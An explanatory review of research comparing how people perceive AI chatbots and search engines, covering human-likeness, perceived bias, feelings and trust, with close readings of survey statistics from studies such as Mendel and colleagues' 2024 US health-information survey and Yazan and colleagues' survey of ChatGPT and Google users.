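# How people perceive AI chatbots compared with search engines: human-likeness, bias and trust

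## What is being compared, and why a chatbot might seem human and impartial

People looking for information online can use a search engine such as Google or ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have studied how users perceive the two. Many users describe chatbots as more human-like, less biased and more pleasant to use than search engines. Some groups also trust chatbots more, while others trust them less, and the results depend in part on how a study defines trust.

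It is a little odd that a chatbot can seem both human-like and unbiased. People have opinions, employers and things to sell, so one would expect a tool that resembles a person to seem more partial than a list of links. Explaining the combination requires some theory, most of it older than chatbots. It also requires knowing which versions of the tools users had, because the tools have changed a good deal since researchers began studying these perceptions.

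### Search engines, chatbots and AI summaries

A search engine retrieves existing web pages and answers a query mainly with a ranked list of links to them, often with advertisements among the links. The user tries one link after another, interprets the pages and puts together an answer, which takes some skill.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge body of human writing. It answers in its own sentences and takes follow-up questions. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State University, regards this back-and-forth as the main difference from Google. In Penn State News' *Q&A* with Sundar and the graduate student Yongnam Jung, Sundar compares ChatGPT to a butler. Each reply depends on the user's latest message and the earlier ones, so the tool seems to serve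 that user in particular. Writing by predicting likely words also produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

Chatbots combine information from several sources into one answer, whereas search engines leave users to do this themselves. This difference will probably outlast any difference in citations. Jung's interviewees gave missing references as a reason for doubting ChatGPT, but many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) compared Google with Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot (now Copilot) that already listed its sources in the summer of 2023. Users could reach sources with either tool, but with Google they had to find, open and weigh several sites themselves, while Bing-Chat gave them one combined answer and listed its sources.

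An AI summary is a generated answer that a search engine places above its links. Google's version, AI Overviews, reached US users in 2024. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, describe ChatGPT and Google search as converging, since ChatGPT gained a feature that fetches live web results and Google built generated text into search. In 2025 Google launched AI Mode, a chat interface inside its search engine. It reached US users in May and the rest of the world in August. ARY News' *Google merges AI Overviews with conversational 'AI Mode' for seamless search* explains that users at first had to guess whether a question called for the ordinary search box or the chat tab.

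Since January 2026, Google users have been able to type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode without losing the context. Google's *Just ask anything* calls this "one fluid experience". At launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026), clicking "Show more" opened a panel over the search results, and a small X in the corner brought the links back. Google redesigned the search box in May 2026, when AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to WrittenlyHub's *Google Redesigns Its Search Box and Merges AI Overviews with AI Mode*. Android Authority's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) reported that by the end of August some summaries on desktop computers opened fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions already visible.

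So a survey question about "Google" means something different now than it did in early 2024. Respondents then could picture Google as a page of links, separate from a chat window, but respondents today may have had a conversation with Google itself. The older results are still relevant to comparing links with conversation, but less relevant to comparing the brands.

### What the studies measure

Whether people trust chatbots is too broad a question to test, so researchers have split it into narrower ones. Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, surveyed Americans who used both chatbots and search engines for health questions, and asked separately about trust, bias, feelings and human-likeness. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during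 information search with ChatGPT*, had people rate individual texts as well as the tools that supposedly produced them. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, collected credibility ratings for true and false health texts. The table lists the measures that recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
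|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness (anthropomorphism) | How far a person feels that a tool has human qualities | Yazan and colleagues: agreement that ChatGPT "has a personality or human-like qualities" |
| Perceived bias | How far a tool's answers seem to favour some side or interest, whether or not they do | Mendel and colleagues: whether results seem biased, and whether they benefit advertisers |
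| Feelings | The emotions that go with using a tool and reading its results | Mendel and colleagues: positive and negative feelings, from "not at all" to "extremely" |
| Source trust | A general rating of how trustworthy a tool is | Anderl and colleagues: "How trustworthy do you find information from the following sources?" |
| Message credibility | How accurate and believable one particular text seems | Anderl and colleagues: how accurate, trustworthy and believable each excerpt is |
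| Discernment | The gap between the credibility of accurate texts and that of inaccurate ones | Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero: ratings of two true health texts against ratings of two false ones |
| Reliance | What people do with an answer | Accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance) |

Source trust and message credibility can differ. A person may have a low opinion of ChatGPT in general and still find one of its answers convincing. In experiments by Anderl and colleagues, the tool with the best general rating was not the one whose texts people believed most.

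Suppose readers rate the credibility of accurate texts at 5 out of 7 and inaccurate texts at 4. The one-point gap is a measure of their discernment. If a chat window raises the ratings to 6 and 5, readers believe everything a bit more, but the gap stays the same. If it raises only the rating for inaccurate texts, from 4 to 5, the gap disappears and readers can no longer tell the texts apart. Average credibility rises less in the second case, even though discernment suffers more, so reporting only average credibility would hide this loss.

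Human-likeness is probably the hardest of these qualities to measure. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On the rating scales, almost 68 percent placed the chatbot on the human-like side and 75 percent rated it as conscious. When asked to explain in their own words what had made it feel human or not, about 32 percent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 percent how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22 percent how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People will apparently rate a chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire offers the word, but they rarely have consciousness in mind when a chatbot seems human to them.

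Ratings of any sort also don't measure behaviour directly. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore added a trust game, a task from economics in which a player with real money at stake decides how much to hand to a partner who might not return it. Studies of reliance instead record whether people adopt an answer that the researchers know is wrong.

### How to read the ratings

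Most of these numbers come from agreement scales (Likert scales). Respondents read a statement such as "I find ChatGPT to be trustworthy" and pick a number, usually from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 or 7 for strong agreement. The numbers show order but not amount, so a 6 is not twice as much trust as a 3, and two people who trust a tool equally may pick different numbers. One tool can also score higher than another while both are below the neutral midpoint. Yazan and colleagues used one statement for trust and one for human-likeness, which keeps the questionnaire short but lets each respondent decide what "trustworthy" means.

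Mendel and colleagues used a within-subjects design, meaning that the same 281 respondents rated both chatbots and search engines. A generous rater scores both tools higher, which doesn't skew the comparison, so the survey can detect fairly small differences. But respondents can tell which difference the researchers are looking for and may exaggerate it. Such a survey also reaches only people who know both tools.

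A between-subjects design randomly assigns people to different versions and compares the groups. Participants don't know what the other groups saw, but differences between individuals add noise, so researchers need more participants. Many experiments combine between-subjects and within-subjects designs. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, for example, varied format between subjects and truth within subjects. They assigned each of 405 participants to a single format, either an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and everyone read two true and two false texts in that format.

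The phrase "no significant difference" is easy to misread. Mendel and colleagues report no significant difference in trust between the two tools, with a P value of 0.56. This means that if the whole population of such users trusted both tools equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 56 out of 100 samples of the same size. The survey therefore gives no good reason to think that trust differs, but it does not show that trust is equal. The sample may be too small to detect a modest gap, or some respondents may strongly favour the chatbot and about as many the search engine, so that their opinions cancel out. To show that two tools are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to name the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the data rule out any difference that large or larger. An ordinary test for a difference does not show this, even when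 the P value is high.

### Why a conversation feels like a person

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people apply social rules to computers and television automatically and without noticing. Their standard example is politeness. People give kinder opinions of someone's work when that person asks than when a third party does. In a laboratory experiment, students took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when an identical computer in another room did.

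The explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people react to social cues first and correct themselves later, if they have effort to spare. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had a hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence. A senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed right away.

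This theory, which researchers call Computers Are Social Actors, describes how people react to machines rather than what they believe about them. Reeves and Nass insisted that people respond socially to machines while knowing that they are machines, and that people cannot report this response even if they want to. A survey question about how human a chatbot seems therefore measures a conscious impression instead of the automatic reaction. The two may go together, but the theory does not imply that they must.

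Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants. The original, with ten people in each group, had found average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Heyselaar found 5.7 on both. This result rules out a politeness effect as large as the original, but a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction is still possible. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, but also suggests that participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data and so been equally polite to both.

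A failure on a desktop computer does not settle whether the theory holds for chatbots. The machine in the politeness experiment called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested a self or emotions, whereas a chatbot converses. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues on these grounds that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer and give off stronger social cues. Novelty may not fully explain why chatbots seem human, however. If the impression wore off with use, heavy users of AI should report less of it than light users, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived human-likeness between the two groups. This is only weak evidence, because it is a null result about conscious ratings.

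Social presence is the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being rather than an object. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* distinguishes this feeling from the social-actors theory, which explains why cues such as voice or conversational style trigger social responses. Social presence is the resulting sense of another entity. Researchers measure it by asking people about it; Anderl and colleagues, for example, asked participants how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being while they read or listened.

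If a chatbot feels like a conversation partner, people may also expect it to be truthful, as they expect other partners to be. The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation depends on shared maxims. One of them, the maxim of quality, is to try to be truthful, and listeners count on speakers to follow it. Anderl and colleagues reasoned that people expect the same of a machine that converses. If so, the same paragraph should seem more credible as a chat reply than as an encyclopedia entry, especially when it contains errors that a trusting reader would overlook. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero draw on a related idea, truth-default theory, which holds that people take messages as true until something makes them suspicious.

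This default may not be strong online. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people wrongly rejected true information more often than they wrongly accepted false information. People may start out suspicious on the internet, in which case a conversational format could instead matter by reducing suspicion that a plain web page would leave in place.

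Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in a message. The easier a text is to process, the truer it tends to feel, even if the reader does not imagine a person behind it. Plain words, a large font and good contrast all help. Repetition has the same effect, which is one reason why familiar falsehoods gain credibility. Language models write grammatical, well-organised prose by default, so their answers should benefit from fluency even when readers do not know that a machine wrote them. This should give chatbots an advantage over a messy page of search results or a clumsy forum post, but not over good human writing, such as a well-edited encyclopedia article. Experiments that hold the text constant and vary its format can test whether social presence and fluency make it more credible.

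### Why a machine seems impartial

The usual explanation for why a chatbot might seem unbiased is Sundar's machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that because machines have no feelings or motives, their output must be more objective than a person's. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues point out that this shortcut is misleading, since machines make errors and people can manipulate them. They saw many of their participants rely on it with Bing-Chat.

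People differ in how readily they take the shortcut. *Machine heuristic (2024)* developed a seven-item scale to measure this, using three surveys with 1,129 respondents in total. The labels people attached to machines in these surveys fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The heuristic would predict "fair" and "expert", but "rigid" and "superfluous" are negative and fit a rival body of research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on automated systems, especially after seeing one make a mistake. People doubt that an algorithm can grasp context or the particulars of a case. *When AI admits its flaws*, a paper on advertising, describes messages from a machine as seeming objective and, for the same reason, cold and impersonal.

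The machine heuristic alone doesn't explain why a chatbot would seem more impartial than Google, because Google's results are also ranked by a machine. The most likely explanation is what users can see. A page of search results shows sponsored links and the names of publishers, some with a known slant or a product to sell. The kind of chatbot that most of these respondents knew gave a single answer in an even tone, with no advertisement beside it. Yazan and colleagues found that users liked the absence of advertisements in ChatGPT, including people who used it little and trusted it less. When people call a chatbot "less biased", then, they may mean that it is not trying to sell them anything, which is a narrower judgement than calling it objective, and one that may not last. Jung's interviewees, however, gave Google credit for labelling its advertisements, because the labels looked like an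 effort to be transparent.

### Human in manner, machine in motive

"Human" and "unbiased" mostly do not conflict, given what people mean by each. Participants in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues judged human-likeness by the flow of the conversation, the chatbot's speed, and whether it understood their perspective. Bias involves wanting the listener to believe or buy something. A chatbot can converse in a humanlike way without seeming to have such a motive, much as Sundar's butler is attentive but has no stake in the question.

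The theory also allows for the opposite prediction. Sundar expected a human-looking interface to weaken the machine heuristic, since people use this shortcut only when something seems like a machine. If so, a chatbot should seem more biased as it becomes more human-like. Survey averages can't show which prediction is right. If most respondents call a chatbot human-like and the average respondent calls it less biased, those impressions may come from the same people or from largely different ones. To find out, researchers need to compare each respondent's two ratings.

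How seeming human or impartial affects trust depends on the kind of trust. Cognitive trust depends on how accurate and knowledgeable the tool seems, and affective trust on whose interests it seems to serve. A human manner might raise affective trust through warmth, or lower it by suggesting a hidden agenda. An impression of machine objectivity might raise cognitive trust. It might also raise affective trust by reassuring people that nobody is working against them, although the accompanying coldness tends to lower it.

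Experiments that vary human-likeness have also produced mixed results. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception (2026)* tested different designs of a financial decision-support system on 1,256 people. Human-likeness made the system seem less risky by raising both cognitive and affective trust. But, at least for the path through cognitive trust, this held for people who knew little about finance. Among those who knew a lot, a system that seemed more human also seemed riskier. In the second experiment of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries, a friendlier and more informal chatbot seemed more human but no more competent or intelligent. It did not raise trust everywhere, and design choices that raised trust in one country could reduce it in another.

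A single question about trust combines all of this into one number. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* examined a widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and found that scores rose both when a system performed better and when it showed more integrity. Two tools can therefore get the same score for opposite reasons. Mendel and colleagues suggest that this is why people in their survey trusted chatbots and search engines about equally. The search engine seemed more useful, which may have raised cognitive trust, but it also seemed to serve advertisers, which may have lowered affective trust. They did not measure the two kinds of trust separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

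## A US survey of people who use both tools for health questions

Mendel and colleagues had the same people rate chatbots and search engines on nearly all the perceptions that researchers in this area study, so their survey is the most direct comparison of the two tools. Respondents found chatbots more human, less biased and less upsetting than search engines, but also less useful. Their trust in the two tools did not clearly differ. All the questions concerned health, where a wrong answer can do harm and many search results come from sites that sell something, so the contrast might be weaker for topics such as recipes or history homework.

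### Who took part

In February 2024 the researchers recruited 2,002 US adults through Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants. A brief screening survey asked whether they used search engines or chatbots for health questions. Of the 2,002, 1,913 (95.6 percent) used search engines and 642 (32.1 percent) used chatbots. The abstract gives the chatbot figure as 32.6 percent, apparently by mistake, and later papers such as *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* have repeated it.

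Chatbot users differed from the panel as a whole. Men's odds of using a chatbot for health questions were 1.63 times women's. Compared with White respondents, the odds were 1.9 times as high for Black respondents and 1.66 times as high for Asian respondents. People who called their health excellent were more likely to use chatbots than people who called it good. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of self-rated smartphone skill was associated with odds about a quarter higher.

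The main survey took about ten minutes and paid $2.50. The researchers randomly selected 300 people who used both tools for health questions, then kept the 281 who confirmed that they used chatbots this way and passed the attention checks. Most had ChatGPT and Google in mind, since 218 used no other chatbot and 228 used no other search engine.

Most respondents (174, or 62 percent) said they turned first to a search engine when they had a health question. Fifty started with their doctor, by making an appointment (19), calling (17) or messaging (14), and 39 (14 percent) started with a chatbot. Mendel and colleagues describe chatbots as the second most common starting point because they counted the three ways of contacting a doctor separately.

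Respondents also reported using search engines more often, about 6.9 times in the past year against 4.7 for chatbots. They used the two for similar questions. For example, 239 people said they asked a search engine about symptoms and 227 said they asked a chatbot. The researchers found a significant difference only for administrative questions, which 112 people took to a search engine and 60 to a chatbot. Still, more people used search engines than chatbots for all six topics, including diagnoses (133 against 95). The researchers' test adjusts for multiple comparisons, which reduces the risk of false positives but also makes moderate differences like the one for diagnoses harder to establish.

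### What they thought of each tool

Most of the ratings used a seven-point agreement scale. Usefulness meant whether the tool would help people do what they were trying to do, and relevance meant whether its output suited their own health needs. Trustworthiness meant how much people "trust and rely on" a tool to answer health questions. This definition combines trust with reliance, but people can rely on a tool they don't trust. For example, someone might use a tool because it is quick and then check its answer.

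The researchers compared the tools using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits ratings bunched at one end of a scale. The test takes the difference between each person's two ratings and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction. It then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour one tool. If people lean neither way, this sum, called W, should be about half the total of all the ranks.

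W is a poor guide to the size of a difference because it also depends on how many people rated the two tools differently. It was 20,708 for benefit to advertisers and 9,533.5 for bias, but that doesn't mean the first difference is twice as large. The article's main text gives no medians for the two tools and no effect sizes, but a rough effect size, r, can be calculated from each P value. The P value corresponds to a z score, which is the number of standard errors between the result and no difference, and r is z divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For positive feelings, P is 0.01, so z is about 2.58. With 281 respondents, r is about 0.15. By convention, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Where the researchers give only an upper limit for P, this method gives only a lower limit for r.

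| Rating | Which tool scored higher | P value | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are biased | Search engine | below 0.001 | at least 0.20 |
| Results benefit advertisers | Search engine | below 0.001 | at least 0.20 |
| Negative feelings about results | Search engine | below 0.001 | at least 0.20 |
| Positive feelings about results | Chatbot | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | Search engine | below 0.01 | at least 0.15 |
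| Could replace my doctor | Search engine | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Relevance | No significant difference (search engine slightly ahead) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Trustworthiness | No significant difference | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The evidence is strongest for bias, advertisers and negative feelings, where the chatbot did better than the search engine, but these effects could be anything from small to large. The evidence for a difference in positive feelings is weaker. Running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be "significant" by chance. A common remedy is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.006. The difference in positive feelings misses that threshold, and the difference in usefulness may or may not meet it.

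The positive feelings that chatbots produced were also mild, with a median rating significantly below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a rating of 3 means a little positive feeling, not dislike. The chatbot's emotional advantage in this survey was mostly that it upset people less. That makes sense for health questions, since a search about a headache can lead to a page about brain tumours, but the survey can't show whether the cause was the chatbot's tone, its content or the kind of question people brought to it.

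Many respondents apparently saw little difference between the tools. The usual version of the Wilcoxon test leaves out people who rated both the same. If the researchers used that version, the reported relevance figures (W = 7,117, P = 0.07) are possible only if roughly 35 to 45 percent of respondents rated both tools equally relevant. An average difference on one of these scales can therefore come from just over half of the sample, with the rest rating the tools the same.

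### Which tool seems more human

Mendel and colleagues report that 160 of the 281 respondents perceived chatbots as more human than search engines, 32 perceived search engines as more human, and 32 perceived the two as equal. These counts add up to 224, and the article's text does not account for the other 57 respondents, about a fifth of the sample. The reported percentages, 57, 11 and 12, likewise add up to only 80. They also contain a small misprint, because the same count of 32 appears once as 11 percent and once as 12 percent.

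The 57 missing people may have skipped the question or given an answer that fits none of the three groups, such as that neither tool seemed human. Even if all 57 had sided with the search engine, the chatbot would still have led by 160 to 89. Leaving them out raises the chatbot's share from 57 to 71 percent. So it is safe to say that most of these users found chatbots more human than search engines, but the size of the majority among people with an opinion is uncertain.

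The count of 160 people who found ChatGPT more human than a search engine doesn't measure how human either tool seemed to them. It would include a person who would rate ChatGPT 2 out of 7 for human-likeness and Google 1 out of 7, along with a person who feels that ChatGPT is practically a friend.

Although the chatbot seemed human to respondents, they were less inclined to think that a chatbot could replace their doctor than that a search engine could. This is surprising if one expects a humanlike manner to make a chatbot seem more authoritative. Respondents may have been thinking of the pages a search leads to, some of which doctors wrote, or perhaps they felt that friendly conversation is easier to produce than medical knowledge.

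Each respondent answered questions about both human-likeness and bias, but the researchers report only the overall results. They could have checked whether the bias gap was wider or narrower among the 160 than among everyone else. A wider gap would suggest that a human manner makes a chatbot seem more impartial, or at least no less so, while a narrower one would support Sundar's expectation that people stop seeing a machine as objective once it seems human.

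### Why the trust ratings came out level

People trusted search engines about as much as chatbots, even though chatbots seemed less biased and less commercial. Mendel and colleagues suggest that search engines seemed more competent, and that this advantage in cognitive trust cancelled out their disadvantage in affective trust.

Their results are consistent with this account, but usefulness is an imperfect measure of perceived accuracy. People used search engines much more than chatbots for administrative questions, such as those about insurance or appointments, and a tool that helps with more kinds of questions is more useful even if its medical answers are no more accurate. The researchers attributed chatbots' lower usefulness to missing references and false statements. That is plausible for early 2024, but they did not ask people for their reasons.

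The distinction between the two kinds of trust comes from research on people. Mendel and colleagues cite *Relationship Between Internet Health Information and Patient Compliance Based on Trust* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 336 people in China about their doctors. Patients who thought their doctor competent also tended to feel that the doctor cared about them, and the link was strong (a path coefficient of 0.58). The two kinds of trust could still favour different tools and cancel out, because this finding is about differences between patients, not between tools. In the same way, patients who think highly of a doctor's skill may also think highly of that doctor's kindness, even if one clinic has the more skilful doctors and another the kinder ones.

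The Chinese survey casts doubt on whether the two kinds of trust carry equal weight. In their main model, Lu and colleagues found that affective trust strongly predicted whether patients followed their doctor's advice (0.66), while cognitive trust had no significant direct effect (0.17). If people judged websites and chatbots the way these patients judged doctors, the chatbot's advantage on motives should have outweighed the search engine's advantage on usefulness, and people should have trusted the chatbot more. However, in a simpler analysis of the same data, the two kinds of trust had nearly equal weight (0.38 and 0.33), and following a doctor's advice differs from rating an information tool. It would be something of a coincidence if competence and motives counted exactly equally when people rate ChatGPT, but nobody knows how people weigh them.

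Mendel and colleagues could have measured competence and benevolence separately without difficulty. The Human-Computer Trust Scale, which they cite for their definition of trustworthiness, has a separate set of questions for each. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) includes a revised version with nine items. Two are about whether a system is competent and does its job well. Three are about benevolence, including whether it "will act in my best interest". The others cover risk and whether laws and regulations protect the user. Researchers average all nine items for an overall score, but can also average each set separately.

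Suppose search engines scored 5.5 for competence and 4.5 for benevolence, chatbots scored the reverse, and each set of questions counted equally. Both tools would average 5, and only the separate scores would show that people trusted them for different reasons. If both tools instead scored about 5 on everything, the explanation that the differences cancel out would be wrong. The benevolence questions would need care, because one asks whether the system is interested in understanding the user's needs and preferences. A chatbot that asks polite follow-up questions would probably score well on that question regardless of who was funding the chatbot.

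The existing survey data allow a partial test of this explanation, because each respondent rated both tools on usefulness, benefit to advertisers and trust. If the explanation is right, then among people who saw the same difference in commercial motives, those who saw the largest usefulness advantage for search engines should have trusted search engines more. Among people who found the tools equally useful, those who saw the largest difference in commercial motives should have leaned towards trusting the chatbot. Mendel and colleagues offer the anonymised data to other researchers on reasonable request. The analysis would not prove what caused what, but it could refute the explanation if neither pattern appeared.

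People may also give most online sources similar trust ratings when a questionnaire asks about them in general. Yun and Bickmore (2025), who also recruited on Prolific, report in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* that trust varied little across source types, including search engines, chatbots, forums and social media. If a general question about trust barely distinguishes a health website from a forum, it may be too imprecise to distinguish Google from ChatGPT, and two opposing forces aren't needed to explain a null result.

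The null result for trust has an effect size of about 0.03, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. A medium or large difference in trust between the tools is therefore very unlikely in the population these respondents came from, but a difference as large as the one for positive feelings is still barely possible.

### Whom and what the results describe

The largest limitation is that the main survey included only people who used both tools for health questions. Of the people screened, 96 percent already used search engines this way, so that requirement excluded hardly anyone, but the two thirds who did not use chatbots were left out. Some of them had presumably never thought of asking a chatbot about their health, and others must have avoided it because they distrusted it. The chatbot ratings therefore came only from people who had already decided that chatbots were worth using,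 while the search engine ratings came from almost the full range of users and doubters. The two tools received similar trust ratings, but this probably overstates how much Americans in general trusted chatbots in 2024. The results on bias and feelings may also be too favorable to chatbots.

People on Prolific are also more comfortable with technology than the general public, as Mendel and colleagues acknowledge. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, which TribLive reported in 2026, 32 percent of adults had turned to AI for health advice in the past year and 68 percent to search engines. Two years earlier, the same share of the Prolific panel had used chatbots, and a much larger share had used search engines. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the 2024 respondents were early adopters. They may like chatbots more than later users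 do, or they may have had more time to notice the mistakes.

Respondents had to remember how past results had made them feel, perhaps months earlier, and sum up a year of very different questions in a single number. Someone who had asked ChatGPT to explain a routine test result and Google about a frightening lump might well remember the chatbot as less upsetting, even if both would have been equally upsetting on the same question. The researchers recognise the problem of grouping all health questions together and propose that future surveys ask about each type separately. That would help, but only an experiment that gives both tools the same question can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question.

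Finally, the respondents rated the products as they were in February 2024. ChatGPT then had no advertising and rarely showed its sources, and Google had not yet put AI summaries above its links for the general public. Mendel and colleagues thought that references might make chatbots more useful and trustworthy, and many chatbots now provide them. If the lack of references made chatbots seem less useful, the usefulness gap should have narrowed. The gap in perceived commercial motives may also have narrowed, because some chatbots now show advertisements. Even if competence and motives did balance in 2024, there is no particular reason to expect that they have shifted by the same amount since.

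## Other surveys of users and of the general public

The roughly equal trust ratings for chatbots and search engines in the survey by Mendel and colleagues could come from people who see little difference between the tools, or from two groups whose opposite preferences cancel out. Yazan and colleagues found two such groups in their US survey. People who used ChatGPT every day trusted it slightly more than Google, while occasional users trusted Google much more. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that three quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots at all give doubts about accuracy as a reason.

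### Daily users and occasional users

Yazan and colleagues recruited 200 Americans through Prolific who had experience with both ChatGPT and Google, and told them that the questions were about looking for information, not about coding or creative writing. The final sample was 173 people, of whom 113 used both tools daily. The other 60 used Google daily and ChatGPT weekly or monthly. The researchers left out eight people who said they never used ChatGPT and nine who used ChatGPT daily but not Google, which probably removed some of the strongest opinions in both directions.

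| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite incorrect information | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
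| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite incorrect information | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Daily users of both tools and occasional users differed significantly on everything except trust in Google. When they had to pick the tool they trusted more, 58 percent of the daily users chose ChatGPT, compared with 17 percent of the occasional users.

Pooling the two groups gives an average trust rating of 4.01 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for Google, with about 44 percent of the whole sample choosing ChatGPT. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that people trust the tools about equally. The totals also depend on the mix of people. About two thirds of this sample used ChatGPT daily, but only about half of chatbot users in Pew's national sample were daily users. If the two groups in Yazan and colleagues' survey counted equally, ChatGPT would average 3.88 and Google 4.08, doubling Google's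 lead without any change in individual ratings.

The results also suggest that ChatGPT seems much more human-like to people who use a chatbot every day than to occasional users. Occasional users averaged almost exactly the neutral midpoint, with 40 percent agreeing and 28 percent disagreeing. The questionnaire had no matching question about Google and none about bias, so the results can't confirm that people find chatbots more human or less biased than search engines.

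Both groups gave personalised responses as their main reason for preferring ChatGPT. Daily users of both tools put clearer answers second, while occasional users put speed on certain kinds of query second. When asked about design, occasional users most often chose the absence of advertisements, which was also the only design feature that the two groups liked about equally. Among occasional users who neither trusted ChatGPT nor found it human-like, the absence of advertisements was the only feature with noticeable support.

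The questions about incorrect information are harder to interpret. One asked whether people would choose ChatGPT for its personal, human-like feel even though some of its answers are wrong or misleading. Yazan and colleagues treat agreement as a willingness to trade factual accuracy for a better experience. But someone who prefers ChatGPT might agree without giving much thought to the part about wrong answers. Google sometimes leads people to incorrect information too, so someone who thinks the tools are about equally error-prone could agree without giving up any accuracy. The daily users' averages were also only around 3.5, halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree".

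Another explanation from Yazan and colleagues is that people who use both tools may start with ChatGPT and check its answers on Google, so errors would matter less to them. The survey didn't ask about checking, so this is a guess. The occasional users leaned against all three trade-offs, and they considered convenience a significantly worse reason to accept errors than a human-like or conversational manner.

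In Yazan and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT use fell steadily with age, but trust in it rose and fell, averaging 3.81 among people aged 18 to 30, 4.26 from 30 to 40, 3.79 from 40 to 55, and 4.15 above 55. The researchers describe adults aged 30 to 55 as using ChatGPT less often than younger adults but trusting it more, which fits only the 30-to-40 group. They describe the over-55s as less trusting, but that group had the second-highest average trust, although it was the least willing to accept errors in exchange for ease or a human manner.

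Each age group had only 32 to 51 people, so much of this up-and-down pattern could be due to chance. Selection may also have raised the older group's ratings. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of US adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Older people who use ChatGPT and take online surveys are therefore unusual, and probably view the technology more favourably than most people their age.

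### Why the link between human-likeness and trust doesn't show a cause

Of the people who used both tools daily, 70 percent trusted ChatGPT and also found it human-like. The human-likeness may not have produced the trust. Yazan and colleagues' title mentions the "influence" of human-likeness, but in their conclusion they call the direction of the relationship an open question, which is the safer position.

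Frequent use could make people rate ChatGPT as both more human-like and more trustworthy, even if neither impression affects the other. They would get used to its conversational manner and also learn which questions it answers well. Trust could also make a chatbot seem more human, since people who trust it may tell it more about themselves and get more personal replies. Or enthusiasm for new technology could lead the same people to use ChatGPT often, trust it and see a personality in it.

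People also leave the daily group. If ChatGPT gives someone a badly wrong answer and they cut back to once a month, average trust among the remaining daily users goes up, even though using ChatGPT hasn't made anyone trust it more. Finally, some people give high ratings to everything. The daily users of both also rated Google a little higher, which hints at this, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

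Among the survey's 60 occasional users, 33 percent gave high ratings for both trust and human-likeness, and 38 percent gave low ratings for both. If the two ratings had been unrelated, no more than about 23 percent would have given high ratings for both. The ratings were therefore correlated even among people who all used ChatGPT fairly rarely. This suggests that frequency of use isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other possibilities.

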